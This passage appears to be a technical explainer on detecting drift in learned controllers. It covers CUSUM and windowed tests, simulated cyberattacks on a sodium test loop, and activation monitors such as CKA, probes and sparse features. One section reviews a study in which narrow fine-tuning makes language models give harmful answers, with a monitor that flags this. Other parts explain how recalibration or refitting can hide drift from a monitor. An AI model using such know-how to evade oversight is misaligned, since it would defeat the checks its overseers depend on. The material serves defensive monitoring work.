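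An active controller makes the signal harder to interpret because the measured recovery depends on both the aircraft and the controller. Van Beers and colleagues note that this makes it hard to identify the moment of instability, so they look only for shifts from a reference record of normal flight. Their indicator does not show the cause of a shift or how much margin remains. A controller update could also change the recovery speed, and if staff then recorded a new reference, it would hide any earlier decline.

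Drift in the controller itself can make the signal reassuring at first. In the water tank with a six-second pump delay, the level recovers faster as the gain rises to about 3.7 per minute, then more slowly as the gain approaches the stability limit of 15.7. Near that limit the level oscillates with a period of 24 seconds. Readings 12 seconds apart would lie on opposite sides of the target, so their correlation would approach −1 instead of 1, even though readings one second apart would be almost identical.

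Testing variance alongside the mean avoids some of this dependence on timing. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) reviews a score for n readings, scaled so that normal operation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

(n/2) · (x̄² + v − ln v − 1)

where x̄ is their average and v their variance. The score is zero when both are normal and rises if either changes in either direction. For ten readings with an unchanged average, it is 8.1 if the variance quadruples and 3.2 if it falls to a quarter. A fall can matter too, since *Process Monitoring* lists unusually low variability as a sign of a dead sensor or a sticking valve.

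None of these signs need appear when a controller drifts without approaching instability.

### Four detectors on a sodium loop

*A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares four types of detector on data from a test loop at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The loop circulates liquid sodium, like the cooling system of some advanced reactors, but has no nuclear core. The researchers altered recorded readings from 214 sensors and settings to imitate 12 kinds of cyberattack, each at five levels of severity.

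The change-point detector compared each sensor's readings with that sensor's past statistics, using scores that included a CUSUM. A forecasting network predicted the next readings, a dependency detector looked for broken relationships between sensors, and an autoencoder compressed the readings and tried to reconstruct them. The researchers scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen altered reading as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

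| Detector | Average AUC over all scenarios |
|---|---|
| Change-point detection | 0.785 |
| Forecasting network | 0.636 |
| Dependency violations | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder | 0.580 |

Two scenarios come closest to slow drift. The four detectors averaged an AUC of 0.684 on gradual sensor drift combined with dropouts. The dropouts are abrupt, so they may have made this scenario easier to detect than drift alone. The hardest scenario was a gradual loss of precision, in which the altered readings were rounded and noisier. The detectors averaged 0.592 on it.

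Change-point detection did best in 10 of the 12 scenarios, including the sensor drift, but it did worse than guessing on the loss of precision. Rounding had removed the small variations it normally responds to, so it rated the genuine readings as more suspicious than the altered ones. The forecasting network did best in that scenario, scoring 0.689. A test that also responds to unusually low variance might have caught the rounding, although the added noise would partly offset the drop in variance.

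The simple statistical method outperformed the neural networks, which is encouraging for plants with little data, but Blakely and colleagues did minimal tuning and regard the results as a lower bound. The altered data covered hours, not months, and the researchers do not report detection delays. The alterations never reached a working controller, so the study does not test whether feedback would have hidden them.

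In a separate demonstration, the team showed why a monitor should compare readings with the controller's response. They added 5 °C and some noise to one recorded pipe temperature, which put it above the 250 °C at which the pipe's heater should switch off. The recorded heater current did not show the heater switching off, which revealed that the reading was false. A sensor that had really drifted would have passed this check, because the controller would have acted on its reading and switched the heater off. Detecting that fault would require an independent measurement or an energy balance.

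## Why is intermittent drift harder to detect?

Drift that comes and goes produces fewer abnormal readings than permanent drift of the same size, and the normal readings in between pull the average back toward normal. If a shift of size d affects a fraction p of the readings, their average moves by only p·d. *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2020) concludes that intermittent faults in industrial processes are much harder to detect than permanent ones. Such faults often recur from the same cause and tend to get worse, and some become permanent, so the early episodes are worth catching.

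Suppose the controller in the chilled-water plant has drifted only at peak load, where it now runs the pumps 2 points too fast. Staff take one reading a day and adjust it for load and weather, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. Peak load occurs on one day in five, so the average reading rises by only 0.4 points.

A CUSUM, which adds up deviations after subtracting an allowance from each, can also miss intermittent drift. With the earlier allowance of 0.5 and limit of 5, each peak day adds 1.5 to the sum, and each normal day subtracts 0.5 until the sum reaches zero. If every fifth day is a peak day and there is no noise, the sum never exceeds 1.5, because it returns to zero three days after each peak. If the peak days were instead grouped, with four in a row followed by sixteen normal days, their frequency would be the same, but the sum would reach 6 and trigger the alarm.

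Noise eventually pushes the sum over the limit. The table gives the average time to an alarm if peak days fall at random. The figures in the third column are approximate.

| Size of the drift | Drift every day | Drift on peak days, one CUSUM for all readings | Drift on peak days, separate CUSUM for peak load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 days | 33 days | 20 days |
| 1 point | 10 days | 130 days | 52 days |

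### Separate statistics for each operating state

The last column shows the benefit of keeping a separate baseline and sum for each load range, so that normal days no longer reduce the peak-load sum. Comparing averages shows why this helps. After n readings, the overall average has moved by p·d·√n/σ standard errors, and the average of the peak-load readings by d·√(pn)/σ. Matching the evidence from a permanent drift takes 1/p² times as many readings with the overall average (25 times in this plant), but only 1/p times as many with the peak-load average (5 times).

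Separate CUSUMs don't raise the overall rate of false alarms, because each reading still enters only one of them. But staff have to divide the readings in a way that isolates the drift. If the controller goes wrong only when the air is humid and three chillers are running, dividing the readings by load alone will still dilute the evidence. Finer divisions leave fewer readings in each group.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) proposes a similar remedy for image classifiers. Its monitor measures the shift in each group of inputs and reports the largest shift. If the groups aren't already defined, software forms them by clustering similar inputs. Testing every group at each step creates more chances of a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher.

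Drift in rarely visited states remains difficult to detect. If a state occurs on one day in fifty, a separate CUSUM for that state needs about 200 days on average to detect the 2-point drift. If the state occurs only in summer, the alarm may not come until the following year. The baseline is also uncertain, since an average of seven earlier readings has a standard error of almost 0.4 points. Clearing the sum every four weeks would make detection nearly impossible, because the state would occur at most once in most intervals.

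Recalibrating during an episode can also hide the drift and make correct commands look wrong. If staff record a single new baseline for all loads on a peak day, the faulty command becomes the standard. Later peak days then look normal, and commands on ordinary days appear 2 points too low.

Staff can check for controller drift in rare states without waiting for those states to occur by including them among the reference states for the drift distance D. This check does not reveal a fault in the plant, such as a valve that sticks only when it is hot.

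### Matching the test to the length of an episode

A test with a short average detection delay can still miss a brief episode. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2022) therefore proposes maximising the chance of detection within a set time, while limiting the chance of a false alarm in any period of a chosen length. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, keeping that chance below 5% in any 30 readings requires an average of about 585 readings between false alarms. The paper notes that a pollution alarm can still be useful after the episode has ended. The same is often true of a drifting pump controller, since staff can investigate last week's episode before the next one.

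The best test depends on what staff know about how long a drift episode lasts. Sokolov and colleagues show that if staff know nothing about the duration, the maximum-likelihood approach leads to the ordinary CUSUM. If they know an upper limit, it leads to a CUSUM restricted to a recent window of that length, and if they know the exact duration, to a moving sum over that many readings. But the model contains only one episode, so their results do not account for the evidence that a CUSUM loses between repeated episodes.

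A window longer than the drift episode dilutes the drift with normal readings. Suppose an alarm sounds when the average of the last W readings exceeds 3σ/√W, and each episode lasts four readings. With W = 1, the drift must be 3σ to reach the limit without help from noise. With W = 4, it must be only 1.5σ. With W = 16, the limit falls to 0.75σ, but the window also contains 12 normal readings, so the drift must again be 3σ. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that the moving-window test seems sensitive to a mismatch between the window and the duration of the change.

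Zhao and colleagues prove that the best window for guaranteed detection is as long as the shortest of the episode, the gap before it and the gap after it. The gaps matter because Zhao and colleagues also require the alarm to stop between episodes. Staff who only want to know whether a drift keeps recurring can use a longer window. In the chilled-water example, the overall average would reach its limit with a window of about 57 days.

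When staff don't know how long an episode lasts, they can run windows of several lengths at once, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. This increases false alarms, so their method discards alarms that are too brief or that conflict with results from other windows. They tested it on simulated data, including data from a simulated chemical reactor, and assumed that readings were independent. The interval between readings also matters, because no window can reveal an episode that begins and ends between two readings.

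### Looking at spread and extremes

Intermittent drift makes readings more variable. A shift of size d that affects a fraction p of readings adds p(1 − p)d² to their variance. In the chilled-water example, this raises the variance from 1 to 1.64. If the drift sometimes raises the command and sometimes lowers it by the same amount, the average may not change, but the variance still rises.

The share of readings more than three standard deviations above the baseline also rises, from about 0.1% to 3.3%. An ordinary threshold chart would therefore raise an alarm after about 30 days on average, roughly as soon as the CUSUM on all readings. The CUSUM loses its usual advantage, which depends on adding up many deviations in a row.

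### Detecting drift with a learned model

In the March 2026 preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong tested gradual and periodic drift in four simulated locomotion tasks: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. For each task, Hong trained a policy by reinforcement learning and a second network to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. The monitor used the squared prediction error. The drift corrupted the observations while the policy stayed the same, so the experiments concern sensor drift, not controller drift.

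Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a disturbance to the velocity readings. If t is the number of steps since it began, its size was

ε·t for linear drift, or ε·sin(2πt/100) for sinusoidal drift

with 16 settings of ε from 0.0001 to 0.5. Hong ran 80 episodes for each condition and tested three families of detectors. They looked for a sustained rise in the smoothed error, a rise in its variance over 50 steps, or errors above the 95th or 99th percentile of normal errors.

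For linear drift, the detection rate jumped from almost zero to almost 100% once ε passed a threshold. The threshold depended on the task and the detector, ranging from 0.0001 to 0.001 in Ant and from 0.007 to 0.012 in Hopper. Larger prediction networks made smaller errors but did not make smaller drifts detectable. Their errors also varied less in normal operation, and the main detector measured each rise relative to that variation. Hopper had the smallest normal error and the highest threshold, so prediction accuracy is a poor guide to how well a monitor will work.

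In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the policy could fail before any detector raised an alarm. With ε at 0.05, the robot fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, when the disturbance had reached 1.25, and no detector responded. Hong concludes that fragile systems need outside monitoring. However, the robot also fell in about half the episodes with almost no drift, so it had little margin for disturbance.

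Hong also tried a CUSUM, which had a false-positive rate above 95% without drift. Hong attributes this to changes over time in the normal behaviour of the prediction errors, and calls such methods fundamentally unsuited to the task. The length of the episodes may explain much of the result. If the rate counts episodes with at least one alarm, a CUSUM that averages 465 readings between false alarms would raise one in about 78% of 700-step runs, even with ideal independent noise. Hong does not give the CUSUM's settings, so a higher alarm limit might have made it usable.

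### Is periodic drift undetectable?

None of the detectors responded to sinusoidal drift in any task, even at the highest setting. Hong argues that positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no information about the drift. In HalfCheetah with ε at 0.01, linear drift raised the power of the error signal to 201.6 times its normal level, while under sinusoidal drift the power was 0.8 times normal.

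But the linear disturbance was much larger than the sinusoidal one. It had reached 7 after 700 steps, while the sinusoidal one never exceeded 0.01. The linear disturbance's mean square over those steps was more than 300,000 times the sinusoidal one's.

Cancellation is also a poor explanation because squared errors do not cancel by sign. If a disturbance a·sin(2πt/100) passes directly into an otherwise unrelated error r, the average squared error becomes

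average of r² + a²/2

When a is 0.01, the disturbance raises the error by 0.00005, which was too small to detect against the normal error of 0.163 in HalfCheetah.

The drift's size explains less of the failure to detect it at the highest setting, where the sinusoid had an amplitude of 0.5. A linear drift would reach the same peak with ε at about 0.0007. Hopper's detectors responded to linear drift only when ε was at least ten times higher, so we can learn little about periodic drift from their failure to detect the sinusoid. In Ant, though, the most sensitive detectors responded to linear drifts that peaked at about 0.07, but none responded to a sinusoid seven times as large.

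One possible reason is that a slow disturbance changes both the observation from which the network predicts and the next observation, which the monitor compares with the prediction. Much of the disturbance could then cancel out when the monitor subtracts one from the other. This weakness of the error signal would not make the drift undetectable in principle. Hong corrupted only velocities, so a monitor could have compared them with the changes in joint position.

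In Walker2d, detectors raised false alarms in 12 to 44% of episodes with almost no drift. A sinusoidal drift that had no effect should have triggered alarms about as often, but Hong reports a detection rate indistinguishable from zero. The preprint does not explain the difference. Also, its "no drift" condition was a linear drift with ε = 0.0001, at the lower end of the detection thresholds for Ant.

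A matched comparison would give both kinds of disturbance the same peak or the same average squared size, and would include sinusoids larger than 0.5. It would also need several periods, some episodes with no drift, and detectors set to the same false-alarm rate. At least one detector should test for oscillation, so it can combine evidence from all seven cycles.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift compared

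Lamaakal and colleagues, also writing in March 2026, compared patterns of drift on a stream of small photographs. Their "controller" is software that decides how to respond when an image classifier drifts. It can recalibrate the classifier, adapt it to recent images, request correct labels, retrain it, restore an earlier version or hand images to a person. Each response has a cost, and labels arrive 50 steps after the request.

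A step is one image in the stream. Detection time runs from the nominal start of the drift to the first alarm, and recovery time runs from the same point until the error rate is back within the 20% limit.

| Pattern of drift | Steps to detection | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 15 | 58 |
| Gradual, fast ramp | 16 | 63 |
| Gradual, slow ramp | 19 | 72 |
| Recurring, short period | 14 | 61 |
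| Recurring, long period | 15 | 60 |

The reported uncertainty is 2 steps for detection and 5 or 6 for recovery, so only the slow ramp stands out, and not by much. The slow ramp's delay is also understated, because it is measured from a nominal start at the ramp's midpoint, when the drift is already at half strength.

Recurring drift was about as easy to detect as sudden drift, but this does not contradict the dilution argument. The stream swung between normal and fully shifted images, so on average half the shift was present. The monitor also compared recent images with a fixed record from the start of the stream. The shift must also have been large, since 15 steps after a sudden change only about 6% of the monitor's 256-image window came from the new conditions.

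Lamaakal and colleagues argue that gradual drift is mainly a problem of deciding when to verify performance. Their software estimates the error rate from a random sample of n labelled images and adds a margin for uncertainty:

√(ln(π²n²/6δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong result at that step. While the estimate plus the margin stays well below 20% and the monitors are quiet, the software requests few labels. Under slow drift the total approaches the limit gradually, so the software waits longer before it requests more labels and takes corrective action.

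Verification can take far more data than detection. The software divides a total δ of 5% among all future steps, which leaves about 3 in 100 million for step 1,000. By the formula, confirming that the error rate is below 20% at that step would take about 370 labels with no errors among them.

Random checks can also dilute intermittent drift. One of the study's methods for generating drift affects only 15% of images. If the error rate on those images rose from 10% to 50% and stayed at 10% on the rest, the overall rate would be 16%, still within the limit. Lamaakal and colleagues suggest separate guarantees for each group as an extension, much like the separate certificates Usama and Qadir recommend for model updates.

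## Can drift be detected inside the network?

The tests described so far use a controller's measurements, commands and prediction errors. A neural network also produces intermediate numbers, called activations, as each layer processes the output of the layer before it. Engineers with access to the network can record activations, which sometimes change while the commands in ordinary conditions stay the same. But activations also change for harmless reasons, and retraining can alter what they represent.

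### Why activations can change first, or change alone

Suppose one unit in the pump controller's network responds only to a high cooling load. For a load of L per cent it computes

z = (L − 90)/10

and the network adds 8·max(0, z) points to the pump speed. At 70% load, z is −2 and the unit adds nothing. Now suppose that each weekly update lowers the load at which the unit starts to respond by 1 percentage point. After ten weeks, z at 70% load has risen to −1, but the command there has not moved. At full load the pumps already run 8 points faster than they did originally. The command at 70% load will not change until after week 20, whereas a record of z at that load would show the change from the first week.

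Engineers could also have detected this drift from the commands alone by using a reference state at full load. Activations are therefore most useful when engineers have not thought of the right reference state. They can also give early warning when a network chooses between options, as a language model does, because the options' scores can shift a long way before the choice changes. A pump speed varies continuously, so activations give less early warning of changes in it.

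Activations can also change without affecting behaviour. If an update swaps the roles of two units along with their outgoing weights, both activations change but every command stays the same. A unit whose outgoing weights are zero can take any value without changing the commands.

### Comparing two versions on the same inputs

Similarity measures compare a whole layer at once. An engineer runs n reference states through both versions and records the same layer each time. This gives two tables of activations, X and Y, with a row for each state and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's mean, the engineer can compute the linear form of centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019:

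CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. With one unit in each version it equals the squared correlation between them.

Rotating the activations, which includes swapping units, does not change CKA, so a harmless rearrangement causes no false alarm. But CKA also misses a harmful swap, in which the next layer's weights are not rearranged to match. It also depends most on the units that vary most. Suppose one unit tracks the cooling load and another, uncorrelated with it, tracks humidity and has a tenth of the spread. If an update replaces the humidity unit's values with unrelated numbers of the same spread, CKA is still 0.9999. The commands could be badly wrong on humid days if the next layer gives that unit a large weight.

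*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compares CKA with two alternatives on language models. Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Raju's own measure, Shesha, lists the distances between every pair of inputs in each version of the model and defines drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two lists.

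The main comparison covers 23 pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. Shesha gave an average drift of 25.1%, against 12.9% for CKA, which Raju interprets as almost twice the sensitivity. But the two measures have different scales, and there was no independent record of how much each model had changed. Raju attributes the difference partly to Shesha's sensitivity to rotations. Rotations can't explain this result, because the comparison used cosine distances between activations, which rotations don't change.

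The different scales also affect the claim of earlier warning. When Raju added increasing noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and set the alarm at 5% drift for every measure, Shesha raised the alarm before CKA in 19 models and at the same time in the other seven. A measure that gives larger numbers will tend to cross a fixed threshold sooner. Procrustes crossed it earliest of all, but it also raised false alarms in 44% of cases where a model's accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, against 7.3% for the other two. (A figure caption in the paper gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha.)

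The measures differ less in comparisons that don't depend on one threshold. On models with small added changes to their weights, the AUC was 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, Shesha detected 90.2% of the degraded models and Procrustes 85.4%. The choice of threshold therefore seems to matter more than the choice of measure. Engineers could set the threshold from the noise floor, which is how much the activations differ between two training runs on the same data.

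### Reading task progress from a robot policy

A similarity measure gives the size of a change but not its meaning. A linear probe reads one chosen quantity from a layer:

q = w·z + b

where z is now the list of activations, and regression on examples with known values of q supplies the weights w and the constant b.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained probes on π0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The probes estimate the share of the task remaining, defined as 1 − t/T at step t of a successful demonstration lasting T steps. During a new attempt, a monitor subtracts from this estimate the share that would remain at the same step of an average successful run, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. For example, if successful runs average 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100,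 so a probe reading of 0.7 would mean that the robot is behind by 0.2.

The probes needed only successful demonstrations for training and added little computation because the policy produces the activations anyway. They separated failed attempts from successful ones with an AUC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. This accuracy is useful but far from reliable for judging a single attempt.

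### Sparse features that explain a failure

A single unit seldom has a clear meaning, because a network can represent more quantities than it has units by spreading each quantity over several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these quantities. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature values α₁ … α_m, then rebuilds x as

x̂ = c + α₁u₁ + … + α_m·u_m

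where c is a constant and each u is a learned direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(α₁ + … + α_m)

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. The set of directions is called a dictionary.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used such features in a monitor called MIND. They gave features names such as "gripper closing next", and accepted a name only if it was right at least 90% of the time in recordings not used to choose it. They then tested whether a feature influenced the robot by clamping it, or holding it at a high value, while the policy ran in simulation. On OpenVLA, another robot policy, clamping worked for 12 of 14 motion features, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%.

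During a task, MIND tracks how long each named feature stays on and how often it switches. Its alarm score is a weighted sum, so engineers can see which features contributed most. For example, the feature for closing the gripper may turn on while the feature for "gripper near the bowl" stays off. That suggests a premature decision to close the gripper, which an observer could mistake for a misjudged position.

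On π0.5 in simulation, MIND caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor using all the activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. MIND also raised the alarm sooner, with a median delay of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25. The results on a physical robot were much weaker. The main version of MIND had an AUC of 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on the other, and both uncertainty ranges included chance. The operator had stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so there was little failure data to learn from. MIND's written explanations were less reliable than its alarms. For OpenVLA, they gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

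MIND and the progress probes both address failures within a single task, not drift over months. An operator could adapt them by recording the same features or lag in every attempt and running a CUSUM on the averages. A worn gripper could shift those averages too, so the operator would also need to test the policy on stored inputs.

### Distance and direction in language models

In language models, the size of an internal change gives some indication of harmful behaviour, but a monitor that also uses the change's direction does better. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects.

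Before fine-tuning each model, they found directions in one layer for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they instructed the model to display it, then to do the opposite, and took the difference between the average activations. Every ten training steps, they ran the same 115 neutral prompts through the model and computed

Δ_j(k) = (h_k − h₀)·d_j

where h_k is the average activation at checkpoint k (a saved version of the model), h₀ is the average before fine-tuning, and d_j is the direction for trait j. A statistical model then estimated the rate of harmful answers from the seven shifts, and the monitor flagged the checkpoint if the estimate exceeded 6%.

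The monitor was tested on 468 checkpoints of four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 217 of them, the measured rate of harmful answers exceeded 6%.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed, of 217 | Safe checkpoints flagged, of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts along the seven trait directions | 4 | 5 |
| Shift along the one most common direction of change | 41 | 12 |
| Total distance moved | 52 | 5 |
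| Training loss | 102 | 40 |

How far the activations move is still informative. In two of the models, Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on harmless maths problems moved the activations in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and only the distance differed.

A further experiment shows that distance alone is not enough to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on dangerous answers to a set of questions, then separately on harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the four models, the harmless training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous training did. But the models trained on harmless answers gave harmful answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4 to 26.4% for those trained on dangerous answers.

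The monitor seldom gave advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before harmful answers passed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main advantage is that reading activations takes less compute than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint.

The monitor also needed examples of dangerous training. In one test, Nghiem and colleagues left all the harmful-advice data out of the monitor's training, and it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed a dataset about reckless sports, it missed 68.0%. Plant operators rarely have examples of harmful controller drift, although they could create some by training bad versions in a simulator.

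### Using gradients as a monitoring statistic

A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error. In a well-trained model, the gradients from individual observations vary around a stable average, often close to zero. If the process changes, that average shifts.

For a simple example, suppose the last layer of a plant model predicts a temperature change as w·h, where h is −1 at light load and +1 at heavy load. With squared error, the gradient for w is

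−2 · (actual − predicted) · h

If the plant changes so that the error is −0.5 at light load and +0.5 at heavy load, the average error is still zero. But the gradient is −1 at both loads, which shows that w is now too small.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, monitor such gradients in a learned plant model that a planner uses to choose commands. A digital twin is a model that software keeps matched to a physical system using live measurements. At each step the software computes the last layer's gradients, smooths each one with an EWMA that has a weight of 0.05, and combines the smoothed values Z_j into one score:

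T²(t) = Σ (Z_j(t) − m_j)² / v_j

where m_j and v_j are the mean and variance of gradient j in normal operation. The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a limit set from normal data.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated system with two state variables and changed its behaviour abruptly at steps 200 and 1,500. The method raised alarms 7 and 13 steps after these changes. These delays do not apply to their manufacturing example, a simulated metal-printing process whose material properties changed gradually.

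This method detects a change in the plant, not controller drift. It suits a plant model because the next measurement shows whether the prediction was right. A policy that outputs commands directly can't be checked this way unless someone supplies the correct command. But updating the plant model also changes the planner's policy, so the experiment shows how a controller change affects an internal monitor.

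Each update changes the model's weights, so the old gradient statistics no longer apply. The software therefore collected 700 steps of new data to reset the detector. In the run described above, the detector was out of service from step 207 to step 1,056 and again from step 1,513 to step 2,363, which together make up more than half of the 3,000 steps. Chen and colleagues assume no further large change occurs soon after an update. A slow change during those 700 steps would become part of the new record of normal data, as it does when staff reset a baseline.

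The fine-tuning method also affected later detection. In 30 repeated runs, the first alarm always came after seven steps, since no update had yet taken place. The second change was the same in every run too, but the results differed:

- When the updates changed the whole network, the detector missed the second change in 9 runs, and it had already raised false alarms in 7 runs after the first update.
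- When they changed only the last layer, the alarm came substantially later, and false alarms followed the second update in 23 runs.
- When they trained a small set of added weights, the detector missed no changes and raised false alarms in 3 runs.

Chen and colleagues hypothesize that some kinds of fine-tuning make the gradients more variable, which would raise the alarm limit and hide later changes.

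### Why refitting can hide the drift

Probes and sparse features have the same problem as the gradient detector, because fine-tuning can change the activations they read. Suppose a unit in the pump controller encodes the cooling load L as h = L/10, and the output layer sets the pump speed to 10·h. A probe trained on this version estimates the load as 10·h. After a year of updates, the unit's activation is h = L/10 + 0.5. The table shows what happens at 60% load if the output layer stayed the same and if it changed to compensate.

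| | Original | Output layer unchanged | Output layer compensates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation h | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Pump speed | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Load read by the old probe | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Load read by a refitted probe | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pump speed with h held at 6 | 60% | 60% | 55% |

If the output layer compensates, the controller behaves exactly as before and the old probe gives a false alarm. If the output layer is unchanged, the pumps run 5 points too fast, but refitting the probe to measured loads corrects its reading and so hides the drift. CKA would not detect the drift either, because it subtracts each column's mean, which removes any constant shift.

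In this small example, engineers could tell whether the controller had drifted by comparing the pump speeds, without using a probe. They can't always rely on this comparison in a large network, because the output may not yet have changed in any state they have tested.

Refitting a dictionary also adds noise. Ahmed and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same OpenVLA policy from different random starting points, and only 81 to 83% of the named features appeared in both. An engineer who trains a new dictionary after an update might therefore lose nearly a fifth of the names even if the policy has not changed.

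Refitting does not always restore a monitor's reliability. The trait monitor failed on language models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and Nghiem and colleagues could not make it comparably reliable by recalibrating it, possibly because measuring movement from the starting model excludes any earlier harmful change.

### Partial answers

Engineers can run the same stored inputs through every version, as they do for the drift distance D, though the result again covers only those inputs. The trait monitor does this with its 115 neutral prompts and also keeps its seven directions fixed during fine-tuning.

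Engineers can also fit a transformation that maps the new version's activations onto the old version's for a set of reference states, then apply the old probe to the transformed activations. If the transformation is too flexible, it will hide the drift. With 128 units and 100 reference states, for example, an unrestricted linear map can usually match the two sets of activations perfectly, whatever the update did. A rotation is safer because it preserves the length of each activation vector and the distances between vectors, so it can't completely hide drift that changes either. Engineers should still test the transformation on states they didn't use to fit it.

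The last row of the table tests whether an activation still has the same effect. With h clamped (held fixed) at 6, the drifted controller gives the original pump speed of 60%, so the output layer still responds to h in the same way and the shift in h is real drift. The compensated controller gives 55%, which shows that its output layer now responds to h differently. Ahmed and colleagues used clamping to check features within a fixed policy, but engineers could repeat the test after each update.

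Anyone monitoring a network's internal features would need to record each feature's measured effect, because its name can be misleading. On π0.5, clamping the feature named for movement in the positive x direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, the opposite of what its name suggests.

Operators can also choose a fine-tuning method that disturbs the monitor less. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, training a small set of added weights worked best. The activations can still change with this method, however, and it does not prevent unwanted changes in behaviour, since Usama and Qadir found leakage after the same kind of training.

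## How can updates preserve the evidence of drift?

An update hides drift most easily when nobody measures the controller before changing it. Technicians who calibrate instruments avoid this by recording the as-found value before they adjust anything and the as-left value after they finish. The as-found value shows how far the instrument had drifted, even after the adjustment corrects it.

### Two readings at every calibration

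Nuclear plants keep this record carefully because safety systems depend on their sensors. Entergy's *Instrument Performance Monitoring and Drift Trending and Analysis* (2013) is a standard for Grand Gulf, an American plant that wanted to calibrate some instruments every 24 months instead of every 18. If L(k−1) is the as-left value at one calibration and F(k) the as-found value at the next, the drift in between is

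d(k) = F(k) − L(k−1)

A column in Quality Magazine recommends the same comparison for any adjustable instrument because it isolates the drift within each calibration interval. Adding up the differences d over many calibrations gives the total drift, even if technicians corrected the instrument every time.

Engineers at Grand Gulf use the errors they expect between calibrations to set limits on the as-found value. The limits apply in both directions, as in guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, so a large drift towards the safe side also needs an explanation. An instrument that exceeds its limits at two or more of its last five calibrations counts as malfunctioning, and staff should consider replacing it.

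A small drift that is always in the same direction could stay within those limits indefinitely, so engineers also review the average drift periodically and investigate if it has moved further in one direction than the original analysis predicted. If several instruments calibrated in the same procedure all have errors in the same direction, engineers check the test equipment first.

### The same record for a model update

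For a learned controller, the equivalent procedure has four steps:

1. Feed the stored reference states to the controller as found, and save its commands. Save the monitor's baseline, threshold and running sums too.
2. Carry out the update.
3. Feed the same states to the new version and save its commands.
4. Add both sets of results to a permanent record that later updates cannot overwrite, with the reason for the update and the data used.

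*Physical AI* recommends that a robot's operating record also include each observation, the intended action, the measured response, the hardware and software configuration, any human intervention and the verified outcome. Without the measured response, for example, engineers could not later tell whether a command had changed or an actuator had worn.

A gauge drifts between calibrations, which correct it, but a network with fixed weights changes only when it is updated. Let F(k) and L(k) be the as-found and as-left readings at service k. Staff should therefore total the changes between services, F(k) − L(k−1), separately from the changes made by the services, L(k) − F(k). The two totals add up to the net change since the first as-left reading.

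The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the pump controller learns in small steps and, every four weeks, staff subtract 0.8 points from every command. It covers one year, and its values are in percentage points of pump speed.

| Operating state | Total change between services | Total change made by services | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference state | +10.4 | −10.4 | 0 |
| Peak load | +26.0 | −10.4 | +15.6 |
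| Light load | 0 | −10.4 | −10.4 |

In the reference state the net change is zero, but the two totals show that the controller kept drifting and staff kept correcting it. If the weights were fixed between updates, the first total should be exactly zero. Any other result would mean that someone had changed the weights without recording it.

With limits of 2 points, the two-in-five rule would never apply to the reference state, because each interval adds only 0.8 points. The direction of the changes is more informative, because if rises and falls were equally likely, thirteen changes in a row would all go the same way only about once in 4,000 times.

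Sums also accumulate measurement error. If staff took the readings from the running plant, and each reading had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the total over thirteen intervals would combine 26 readings and its error would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Comparing the current controller directly with a preserved copy of the original avoids this accumulation.

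### Running the original controller on recent states

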